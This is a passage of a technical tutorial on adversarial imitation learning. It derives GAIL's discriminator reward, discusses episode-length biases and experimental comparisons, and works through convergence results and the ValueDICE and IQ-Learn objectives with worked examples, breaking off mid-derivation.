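Suppose an expert in a one-state problem chooses three actions 80%, 20% and 0% of the time, and the class contains only rewards that score the second and third actions equally. Any learner that picks the first action 80% of the time earns the expert's return under every reward in the class, so the distance between learner and expert is zero. The entropy bonus then makes the learner split the remaining 20% evenly, so it takes the third action 10% of the time. If that action is a crash with a true reward of $-1$, and the others are worth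 0, the learner's return with $\gamma=0.9$ is $-0.1/(1-0.9)=-1$, against the expert's 0. More demonstrations would not help, because every reward in the class scores the crash the same as the second action.

If the true reward differs from some reward in the class by at most $\delta$ on every state-action pair, a learner that matches the expert on the whole class earns at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ less return than the expert. Abbeel and Ng describe this loss as a graceful degradation. But the bound may be too weak to be useful for a long task with hand-picked features, because the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ multiplies the error. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walking task, Ho and Ermon ran two apprenticeship methods with linear reward classes, and both produced policies that were consistently worse than choosing actions at random.

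Small reward classes remained in use because a learner has to estimate only $k$ feature averages instead of one number for every state-action pair, and the best reward for a given policy often has a simple formula. Ho and Ermon wanted a reward player that could express any difference between learner and expert and still be trained from samples. They allowed every positive reward and chose a penalty that turns the reward player's task into ordinary classification.

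## The GAIL algorithm: a discriminator as the reward

GAIL lets the reward player choose any positive reward. In reward notation, Ho and Ermon's penalty is

$$\psi(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[r - \log(1-e^{-r})\big] \quad \text{if } r>0 \text{ everywhere},$$

and infinite otherwise, so $\phi(r)=\log(1-e^{-r})$. This function rises with $r$ but never exceeds zero, which means the reward player gains less and less by adding to the expert's rewards. Raising the reward on a pair from 0.69 to 1.39 adds 0.41 to $\phi$, and no further increase can add more than 0.29. Reward that the learner collects counts against the reward player in full. The distance between the two occupancy measures is therefore

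$$\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho) = \max_{r>0}\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\log(1-e^{-r})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r].$$

Now let $D(s,a) = 1-e^{-r(s,a)}$, which lies between 0 and 1. Equivalently, $r = -\log(1-D)$, and substituting gives

$$\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho) = \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\log(1-D)].$$

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier, called the discriminator, that receives pairs from the expert and the learner in equal numbers and outputs the probability $D$ that a pair came from the expert. Choosing the best reward has become an ordinary classification problem. (Ho and Ermon use $D$ for the probability that the pair came from the learner, so $D$ and $1-D$ trade places in their formulas.)

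For a single pair, the discriminator maximises $\rho_E\log D+\rho\log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\rho_E/D=\rho/(1-D)$, so the best discriminator and its reward are

$$D=\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E+\rho}, \qquad r=\log\Big(1+\frac{\rho_E}{\rho}\Big).$$

Let $m=(\rho_E+\rho)/2$ be the average of the two occupancy measures. Since $D=\rho_E/(2m)$ and $1-D=\rho/(2m)$, the value at the maximum is

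$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\Vert m)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\Vert m)-2\log 2 = 2\,\mathrm{JS}(\rho_E,\rho)-\log 4,$$

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence in its common definition, the average of the two KL terms.

In the one-state task, the expert chooses the first action 80% of the time and the second 20%. If the learner chooses each action half the time, the best discriminator outputs $0.8/1.3=0.615$ for the first and $0.2/0.7=0.286$ for the second, which gives rewards of 0.96 and 0.34. If the learner matches the expert, $D$ is one half for both actions and both rewards are $\log 2\approx0.69$. These rewards are $\log 2$ higher than those in the Jensen-Shannon row of the earlier table. This added constant can change behaviour only in tasks that end.

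Ho and Ermon generalize this construction by proving that every strictly decreasing convex classification loss yields a reward penalty, and that the corresponding distance is the negative of the lowest loss a classifier can achieve. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) applies the same penalty to rewards on transitions from one state to the next instead of state-action pairs, so a learner can imitate demonstrations that show no actions, such as videos.

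### One round of training

In a large task nobody can compute $\rho$ and $\rho_E$ for every pair. GAIL works from samples, with one neural network for the policy and another for the discriminator. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the pairs it visits.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator that raises the average of $\log D$ over expert pairs plus the average of $\log(1-D)$ over the new pairs.
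3. Give each new pair the reward $-\log(1-D)$, and estimate the long-run worth of each action by adding up the discounted rewards that follow it.
4. Take a policy step that makes actions of high estimated worth more likely.

GAIL follows generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator separates them from real ones. The generator in those networks is trained with gradients passed back directly from the discriminator. In imitation learning, however, the states a policy reaches depend on the environment's transition rule, which the learner does not know, so the policy has to learn from the reward by trial and error. Ho and Ermon update the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the new policy can move from the old one so that a noisy gradient estimate does not ruin it.

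Small steps would be needed even without noise, because the reward becomes out of date as the policy changes. Suppose that, in the one-state task, the 50/50 learner maximised its reward, 0.96 for the first action and 0.34 for the second, with no entropy bonus. It would take the first action every time. The best discriminator would then give the first action a reward of 0.59 and the second an unlimited one, because only the expert takes it. The learner would switch to the second action every time, and would keep alternating between the two after each discriminator update.

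The discriminator's reward also becomes less informative as the learner improves. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that when the learner matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and is uninformative. A new learner trained only on the final rewards, which are 0.69 for both actions, would have no reason to prefer the first action.

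### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning on the true reward and kept about 50 state-action pairs from each recorded trajectory. The table gives average scores (higher is better) for six of the tasks with the fewest demonstrations tried.

| Task | Demonstrations | Random policy | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
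|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Walker (two-legged walker) | 4 | 1 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 4 | −43 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

On the walking and running tasks, GAIL far outperformed cloning when demonstrations were scarce. With 25 demonstrations, the gap on Hopper nearly closed, with GAIL scoring 3,561 and cloning 3,384. On Reacher, cloning outperformed GAIL. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored below a random policy, and adding an entropy bonus with weight 0.001 only raised its score to −32. Ho and Ermon used no entropy bonus on any other task.

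The comparison favours GAIL because it uses thinned-out trajectories. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that researchers thin out the trajectories to make imitation harder, and that cloning competes well with GAIL when it gets the full trajectories. The walking and running scores come from 50 test runs of a single trained policy per setting, so they do not show how much results vary between training runs.

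### Rewards that prolong or end episodes

Many simulated tasks end early, for example when a walking robot falls over. Implementations of GAIL usually stop adding rewards at that point, which is equivalent to giving zero reward afterwards. Because $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, the learner gains by keeping the episode going, whatever the discriminator has learned.

Kostrikov and colleagues show the effect in a task with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. The learner can also step back from state 2 to state 1, and it currently makes this loop once before finishing. The best discriminator outputs 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back, so the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. (The paper gives 0.3 and 0.477 because it uses base-10 logarithms.) With $\gamma=0.99$, the direct route earns 1.78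 and the loop earns 2.44, so reinforcement learning favours the loop even though the step back earns nothing. Even a learner that imitated the expert perfectly would not keep doing so, because with $D=1/2$ on both of the expert's steps, the direct route earns 1.38 and the loop earns 2.05.

Their remedy is to treat the end of an episode as an absorbing state and include it in both the expert's and the learner's data, so the discriminator assigns it a reward too. When the learner matches the expert perfectly, the absorbing state also earns 0.69 per step forever. The direct route is then worth 69.3 and the loop 68.6, because the loop includes one step with no reward.

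Other reward formulas have the opposite bias. The reward $\log D$ is always negative, so the learner gains by ending the episode quickly. AIRL, a later variant of GAIL, uses $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $\log(\rho_E/\rho)$ for the best discriminator and can take either sign. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the learner's samples from the expert's, so most of the learner's rewards under this formula are negative, and agents often learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

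These biases can be large enough to be mistaken for learning. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator on Hopper with a constant output of 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.69 for every step the robot stays upright. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than cloning achieved. On robot-arm tasks that reward finishing quickly, the same reward formula without absorbing states failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected version learned quickly.

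Some of GAIL's success in 2016 may therefore come from a survival bonus, because episodes in Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid end when the robot falls. The bonus cannot explain why GAIL also reached the expert's level on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found the same bias on a larger scale. In tasks with variable episode length and no absorbing state, the reward $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the alternatives. The advantage disappeared once they added an absorbing state.

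### Environment steps and later comparisons

GAIL needs few demonstrations but many steps of interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon trained it for 25 million steps (500 rounds of 50,000) on most of the walking and running tasks, and for 75 million on Humanoid. TRPO needed about as many steps to train the experts on the true reward. A physical robot taking 20 steps a second would have to run continuously for about two weeks to complete 25 million steps.

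GAIL needs many environment steps largely because the policy step requires samples from the current policy, so the data is discarded after each round. Discriminator-Actor-Critic, by Kostrikov and colleagues, keeps all past steps in a replay buffer and trains both the policy and the discriminator from it. On average it needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL. However, its discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies instead of with the current policy, as the theory requires. Reweighting the samples would correct for this, but the weights are hard to estimate and can make the updates erratic. Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found that the algorithm still worked well.

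Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, varying over 50 design choices, and confirmed the advantage of reusing past data. They also found that normalising the inputs often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. Ho and Ermon had expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning significantly, but this helped very little in the larger study because the untrained discriminator and value network quickly degraded the cloned policy.

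With absorbing states in place, AIRL's reward formula did best when the expert was a trained agent, and GAIL's did best with human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's did better on human data because it corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is bounded. AIRL's corresponds to the reverse KL divergence, which is infinite if the learner visits a single pair that the expert never does. The human demonstrators could stop when they considered the task done, but the learner had to act for exactly 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Only two of the tasks had human demonstrations, so this result is a reason to test on human data rather than a general rule.

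Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, held everything else fixed and varied only the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. AIRL's formula was slightly better than GAIL's on simulated robots with fixed episode lengths. It did poorly on small arcade games with variable lengths, probably because its mostly negative rewards encouraged agents to end the game early. They then had a language model propose new formulas, tested 200 of them on one of the games, and arrived at

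$$r = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,\big[\tanh(x)+1\big], \qquad x=\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho}.$$

On that game, the new formula improved returns by 12.5% over GAIL, and it also beat GAIL on average on games and robot tasks outside the search. Chirra and colleagues attribute the gain to how it rewards poor behaviour. At $x=-2$, a value typical of near-random policies, GAIL's reward is 18% of its value at a perfect match, while the new formula's is about 1%. But the formula does not correspond to any divergence of the usual kind, so it has no theoretical guarantee. It also beat GAIL with only three of the five discriminator regularisation methods tested.

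Adversarial imitation is still used on physical robots. *PDM* (2026) trains legged robots with a single discriminator that supplies rewards to two policies at once, one that tracks a reference motion and one that performs a task in the same style. The discriminator can still overfit. Randomness in the policies' actions prevents this, but too much makes the reward less informative.

### Convergence

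Alternating gradient steps may never reach the saddle point that the duality theorem guarantees. For example, $L(x,y)=xy$ is linear in each variable and has its saddle point at the origin. If the players alternate small gradient steps, $(x,y)$ keeps circling the origin at roughly its starting distance. Subtracting $y^2/2$ makes the function strongly concave in $y$, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. This damps the motion, so the same steps converge.

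Another difficulty is that GAIL's objective is not convex in the policy's parameters. *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (Guan, Xu and Liang, 2020) explains that, without more structure, general theory for games of this kind guarantees only a stationary point, where the gradients vanish but a better policy may still exist.

Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, prove global convergence for the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, the cost is quadratic, and the policy multiplies the state by a matrix. They assume exact gradients, a strongly convex penalty on the cost parameters, bounds on those parameters, and a starting policy that keeps the system stable. Alternating gradient steps then converge to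 the game's only saddle point. With an additional regularity condition, the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor at every step. If the cost changes too fast relative to the policy, the proof no longer guarantees that the system stays stable, and if it changes too slowly, the convergence argument fails.

Guan and colleagues cover any task with finitely many states and actions if the objective is strongly concave in the reward's parameters. Their algorithms fit the reward to a set accuracy before each policy step. After $T$ policy steps, the distance from the best achievable objective is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, or roughly $1/T$ for a version of TRPO with a regularised objective. The constants grow as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ or $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, and the cubic factor is a million when $\gamma=0.99$. Even at the optimum, the policy may not match the expert exactly, and the expert's remaining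 advantage under any reward in the class can be as large as the penalty's largest value.

These conditions differ from ordinary practice. A neural discriminator's objective is generally not concave in its weights, and GAIL takes one discriminator step per round instead of fitting the reward first. Guan and colleagues describe an earlier result for very wide neural networks, but it requires a task with a special linear structure and guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The theory also requires the reward to be fitted closely before each policy step, but in the experiments of Orsini and colleagues, discriminators without regularisation worked best when the reward lagged behind the policy, with learning rates at least a hundred times lower than the policy's.

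The entropy bonus can move the saddle point away from the expert's policy, so even a successful search for the saddle point may not recover that policy. *C-GAIL* (2024) proves that, with the bonus, the expert's policy and a discriminator that outputs one half are not an equilibrium of GAIL's training dynamics. Removing the bonus restores the equilibrium. In the one-state task with entropy weight 1, the learner takes the first action about 61% of the time at the saddle point, while the expert takes it 80% of the time.

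In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) tuned a range of imitation algorithms in one experimental setup and mainly recommended considering methods that avoid adversarial training. In their review of later benchmarks, Chirra and colleagues describe mixed results for two such methods, IQ-Learn and the earlier ValueDICE, and report that adversarial methods often do as well or better.

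## Replacing the reward with a Q-function

GAIL has to run each new policy in the environment because its objective contains an average over the learner's own occupancy measure. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019) eliminates this average by writing the reward in terms of a function that behaves like a Q-function. The resulting algorithm, ValueDICE, has no separate reward but still trains a policy against an opposing function. IQ-Learn makes a similar substitution with an entropy bonus, which makes it possible to compute the policy directly from $Q$.

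### ValueDICE's change of variables

ValueDICE minimises the reverse KL divergence between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's. It starts from the Donsker-Varadhan formula, which expresses a KL divergence as a maximisation over functions. In reward notation (the paper uses costs, so its signs are reversed), the formula is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\Vert\rho_E) = \max_r\; -\log \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[e^{-r}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r].$$

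The best reward is $\log(\rho_E/\rho)$ plus any constant. The constant doesn't change the objective because adding $k$ to every reward raises the first term by $k$ and lowers the second by the same amount. In the one-state task, where the expert splits its choices 80/20, a learner that splits them 50/50 gets a reward of 0.47 for the expert's more frequent choice and $-0.92$ for the other.

The second term is the average that requires fresh samples from the learner. To remove it, ValueDICE chooses a function $q(s,a)$ and lets the reward follow from it:

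$$r(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[q(s',a')\big].$$

The idea comes from *DualDICE* (2019), which uses logged data to estimate how often a given policy would visit each state-action pair, relative to how often the pair appears in the log. ValueDICE also learns the policy.

The substitution works because of an identity that follows from the flow constraint. Take any occupancy measure $\rho$ and any function $V$ of the state. Multiply the flow constraint for state $s$ by $V(s)$ and add up over all states:

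$$\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)V(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_s p_0(s)V(s) + \gamma\sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a}\rho(\tilde s,\tilde a)\sum_s P(s\mid\tilde s,\tilde a)V(s).$$

Moving the last term to the left gives the telescoping identity,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s')\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim p_0}[V(s_0)].$$

The name comes from writing the left side out over time. The value of each state after the first then appears twice with opposite signs, once as the current state's value and once as the successor's. These terms cancel, leaving only the starting state's value. In the earlier two-decision task, suppose the learner advances to the second state with probability $x$, and let $V$ be $v_1$ and $v_2$ in the two states and zero after the task ends. With $\gamma=0.9$, the shares of time in the two states are 0.1 and $0.09x$. The left side is $0.1(v_1-0.9x\,v_2)+0.09x\,v_2$,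 which equals $0.1v_1$ whatever the learner does.

The proof uses only the flow constraint on $\rho$. The identity therefore holds for every policy, including the learner's and the expert's, even if $V$ is the value function of a different policy.

To apply it to ValueDICE, let $V_q(s)$ be the average of $q(s,a)$ over the learner's actions in $s$. Under the learner's occupancy measure, $q(s,a)$ and $V_q(s)$ have the same average, so

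$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[V_q(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V_q(s')\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim p_0,\;a_0\sim\pi}\big[q(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

Replacing $q(s,a)$ with $V_q(s)$ would not be valid under the expert's occupancy measure, because the expert chooses its actions differently. The expert's term therefore keeps its full form, and the game becomes

$$\min_\pi\max_q\; -\log\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[e^{-\left(q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[q(s',a')]\right)}\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\,a_0\sim\pi}\big[q(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

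Every state in this objective is a starting state, a state the expert visited, or the successor of a state the expert visited. The learner supplies only actions, which it can sample without taking them in the environment.

The change of variables is valid if the log-ratio of the two occupancy measures is bounded, because no finite $q$ can produce the reward of minus infinity on pairs that only the learner visits.

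In practice ValueDICE also uses past experience from a replay buffer. Unlike Discriminator-Actor-Critic, it mixes 10% buffer data into both the learner's and the expert's distributions, so the divergence between them is still zero only when the learner matches the expert. With one demonstration per task, ValueDICE did about as well as or better than Discriminator-Actor-Critic on every simulated robot task except Walker, where its final policy was slightly worse.

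### Why ValueDICE still needs a separate policy

When $q$ is optimal for the current policy, it is the ordinary Q-function, without entropy bonuses, for the reward $\log(\rho_E/\rho)$ (up to a constant). A policy step on the ValueDICE objective is then exactly a reinforcement learning step on this reward.

Differentiating the objective with respect to the policy shows this. The state that follows an expert pair $(s,a)$ has weight proportional to $\gamma e^{-r(s,a)}$. At the best reward, this weight equals $\gamma\rho/\rho_E$, which turns the average over expert pairs into an average over learner pairs. Starting states have weight $1-\gamma$. By the flow constraint, the two contributions add up to the learner's share of time in each state, which is the weighting in the standard policy gradient. The usual method would need a separate critic to estimate $q$, whereas ValueDICE gets it from the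 same objective that measures the divergence.

The argument requires $q$ to be optimal, but in practice ValueDICE alternates partial updates of $q$ and the policy, as GAIL does with its two networks. Large policy steps can make the learner swing between actions, as in GAIL, because the best policy for a fixed $q$ always takes the action with the highest $q$.

We also cannot discard the policy at the end and recover it from $q$. When the learner matches the expert, $\log(\rho_E/\rho)$ is zero, so the best reward is constant and $q$ has the same value for both actions in the one-state task, even though the policy splits them 80/20.

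Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, keep ValueDICE's $q$ but change the policy step. Their method, O-NAIL, penalises departures from the policy for which $q$ was computed. In each state, the best new policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{q(s,a)}.$$

In the one-state task, the 50/50 learner's two $q$-values differ by $\log 4$, so the update makes the first action four times as likely as the second. This matches the expert's 80/20 split in one step. Tasks with many states take repeated rounds, but Arenz and Neumann prove that, if $q$ is exact, any improvement on the penalised objective reduces the reverse KL divergence, however large the policy step.

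The difference shows in the settings that worked best on HalfCheetah. ValueDICE took one policy step for every five steps on $q$, while O-NAIL took 10,000 policy steps and 1,000 steps on $q$ in each round. O-NAIL still stores the policy separately because its update needs the old policy as well as $q$.

### A one-to-one map between rewards and Q-functions

IQ-Learn changes what the Q-function contains. It uses the soft value of the successor state, which includes the entropy bonus. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the inverse Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ maps a Q-function to the reward

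$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

Garg and colleagues prove that this map is one to one and reaches every reward, so maximising over $Q$ is the same as maximising over $r$.

For finite state and action sets, the proof takes a few lines of linear algebra. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix that averages a function over the next state and the policy's next action, so that $(P_\pi x)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}[x(s',a')]$. Let $h(s,a)$ be the expected entropy of the policy's choice in the next state. Then

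$$r = (I-\gamma P_\pi)\,Q - \gamma h.$$

The vector $h$ depends on the policy but not on $Q$. We need to show that $I-\gamma P_\pi$ is invertible. Suppose $(I-\gamma P_\pi)x=0$, so that $x=\gamma P_\pi x$. An average cannot exceed the largest absolute entry of $x$, so that entry is at most $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma<1$, it must be zero. A square matrix that sends only the zero vector to zero is invertible, so each reward has exactly one Q-function,

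$$Q=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}(r+\gamma h), \qquad (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}=I+\gamma P_\pi+\gamma^2P_\pi^2+\dots$$

The series sums discounted future rewards and entropy bonuses, as a soft Q-function should. The proof fails at $\gamma=1$ because adding a constant to every Q-value then leaves the reward unchanged.

The map depends on the policy. In the one-state task, the same Q-values of 1 and 0 correspond to different rewards under different policies:

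| Probability of the first action | $V^\pi$ | Rewards for $Q=(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.19 | $-0.07,\ -1.07$ |
| 0.73 (the softmax policy) | 1.31 | $-0.18,\ -1.18$ |
| 0.80 | 1.30 | $-0.17,\ -1.17$ |

A Q-function therefore specifies a reward only once we fix a policy or a rule for deriving a policy from $Q$. According to *RIZE* (2025), the idea of representing a reward implicitly through a Q-function dates to work by Piot and others in 2014. IQ-Learn's contribution is to use this idea to solve the regularised game.

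Adding a constant $k$ to every reward adds $k/(1-\gamma)$ to every Q-value and leaves the softmax policy unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* derives a rule of the same form for the econometric model when the payoff shocks have a non-zero mean.

This may help explain why Garg and colleagues' IQ-Learn experiments on the lunar landing task went noticeably better with $\phi(x)=-e^{-x}$ than with $\phi(x)=-e^{-(x+1)}$. Both functions measure the reverse KL divergence, and their best rewards differ only by 1. But with $\gamma=0.99$, the corresponding Q-values differ by 100, which could greatly affect a network whose outputs start near zero. The constant could also matter at the end of an episode, as it does in GAIL.

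### From two players to one

With the penalties used earlier, the game between policy and reward is

$$L(\pi,r)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\phi(r)]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r]-H(\pi).$$

Garg and colleagues substitute $r=\mathcal{T}^\pi Q$ and call the result $J(\pi,Q)$. The last two terms then simplify. Since $H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\rho[-\log\pi]$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_\rho[\mathcal{T}^\pi Q]+H(\pi)
&=\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V^\pi(s')\big]\\
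&=\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[V^\pi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V^\pi(s')\big]\\
&=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[V^\pi(s_0)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line averages over the learner's actions, and the third uses the telescoping identity. The game over policies and Q-functions is therefore

$$J(\pi,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V^\pi(s')\big)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[V^\pi(s_0)\big].$$

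As in ValueDICE, the average over the learner's occupancy measure has disappeared.

Without the entropy bonus and the penalty, $J$ has a direct interpretation. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, arrive at the same objective from a bound on the learner's loss of return:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,Q(s,a')\Big].$$

It measures how much higher $Q$ is for the expert's actions than for the learner's in the states the expert visits. If $Q$ is the learner's Q-function for the true reward, this equals $1-\gamma$ times the difference between the expert's return and the learner's. Maximising over a class that contains this Q-function therefore gives an upper bound on the loss.

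With the entropy bonus, we can solve the policy player's problem for a given $Q$. The definition of the softmax policy gives $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$, where $V$ is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values. Substituting this into the definition of $V^\pi$ gives

$$V^\pi(s)=V(s)-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_Q(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The softmax policy therefore gives every state its highest possible soft value. It minimises the second term of $J$, which has a minus sign in front of the starting value. It also gives every state-action pair its lowest implied reward, as the table above shows for the one-state task. If $\phi$ is non-decreasing, the softmax policy therefore minimises the first term too, and

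$$\min_\pi J(\pi,Q)=J(\pi_Q,Q).$$

Other policies may do equally well if they differ from $\pi_Q$ only in states that do not affect the objective. Replacing $\pi$ with $\pi_Q$ leaves a function of $Q$ alone:

$$J^*(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s')\big)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s_0)], \qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

IQ-Learn maximises this objective, which is concave in $Q$ when $\phi$ is non-decreasing. Log-sum-exp is convex, so the implied reward $Q-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V]$ is concave in $Q$. Applying a concave, non-decreasing function to the reward preserves concavity. The remaining term is also concave because it is a negative multiple of a convex function.

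### A shorter derivation through the optimal Q-function

A second derivation avoids $J(\pi,Q)$ altogether. By the soft Bellman equation, each reward has exactly one optimal soft Q-function, and each $Q$ is optimal for exactly one reward,

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

This correspondence no longer involves a separately chosen policy.

Now hold $r_Q$ fixed and let any policy $\pi$ play against it. Using $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$ and the telescoping identity,

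$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r_Q]+H(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s_0)]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_Q)\big],$$

where the KL divergence compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state. Substituting this into the original game gives

$$L(\pi,r_Q)=J^*(Q)+\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_Q)\big].$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when $\pi=\pi_Q$. Therefore $\min_\pi L(\pi,r_Q)=J^*(Q)$. Since $r_Q$ runs through every reward exactly once as $Q$ runs through every Q-function,

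$$\max_Q J^*(Q)=\max_r\min_\pi L(\pi,r).$$

The maximising $Q$ yields the reward and policy that solve the original game, with no assumption that $\phi$ is non-decreasing.

### Where the shape of phi matters

The two derivations do not both apply to the chi-squared penalty, because its function $\phi(x)=x-cx^2$ rises only until $x=1/(2c)$ and then falls. For Jensen-Shannon and reverse KL, $\phi$ rises throughout its range, so both derivations apply. An upper limit on the reward causes a difficulty like the chi-squared one, because the objective is minus infinity when the reward exceeds the limit.

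Garg and colleagues argue that $J$ has a saddle point for any concave $\phi$. They observe that the best reward against a given policy always lies where $\phi$ is rising. But if we hold $Q$ fixed and change the policy, the implied reward can move past the peak of $\phi$.

Suppose the expert in the one-state task takes the first action 99% of the time, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $c=0.5$. Maximising $J^*$ gives $Q=(0.69,-2.45)$ and $J^*=-0.12$, and the softmax policy takes the first action about 96% of the time. If the policy player instead always takes the second action while $Q$ stays fixed, the implied reward for the first action rises from 0.03 to 2.90, well past the peak at 1, and $J$ falls to $-1.05$. The softmax policy therefore does not minimise $J$, and the solution of the original game is not a saddle point of $J$.

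The second derivation still holds in this example because it keeps $r_Q$ fixed while the policy changes, and the softmax policy remains the best response to this fixed reward. So a learner with a separate policy network should train it towards $\pi_Q$ instead of following the gradient of $J$ with respect to the policy. Garg and colleagues do this, and they warn that adversarial policy updates can move the policy away from the softmax policy where $\phi$ is decreasing.

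Unless $\phi$ is non-decreasing, $J^*$ may not be concave in $Q$. For a finite table of Q-values, every stationary point is still a global maximum. The function $\min_\pi L(\pi,r)$ is concave in the reward for any concave $\phi$, because a minimum of concave functions is concave. The derivative of $r_Q$ with respect to $Q$ is $I-\gamma P_{\pi_Q}$, which is invertible. So if the gradient of $J^*$ with respect to $Q$ is zero, the gradient with respect to the reward is also zero, and the point is a global maximum. This argument does not extend to the weights of a neural network.

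### The two-action task solved

For the original 80/20 expert, we can maximise $J^*$ by hand. Let $p$ be the softmax policy's probability of taking the first action, and let $V$ be the value of the state. Since $Q(a_1)=V+\log p$ and $Q(a_2)=V+\log(1-p)$, subtracting $0.9V$ gives the rewards

$$r_1=0.1V+\log p, \qquad r_2=0.1V+\log(1-p).$$

The objective is therefore

$$J^*=0.8\,\phi(r_1)+0.2\,\phi(r_2)-0.1V.$$

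Choosing $V$ and $p$ is equivalent to choosing the two Q-values. Setting the derivatives with respect to $V$ and $p$ to zero gives

$$0.8\,\phi'(r_1)+0.2\,\phi'(r_2)=1, \qquad \frac{0.8\,\phi'(r_1)}{p}=\frac{0.2\,\phi'(r_2)}{1-p}.$$

Together they imply $0.8\,\phi'(r_1)=p$ and $0.2\,\phi'(r_2)=1-p$. These are the conditions for the best reward against this learner, so maximising over $Q$ alone has recovered the reward player's answer as well. With the chi-squared penalty and $c=0.5$, $\phi'(x)=1-x$, so

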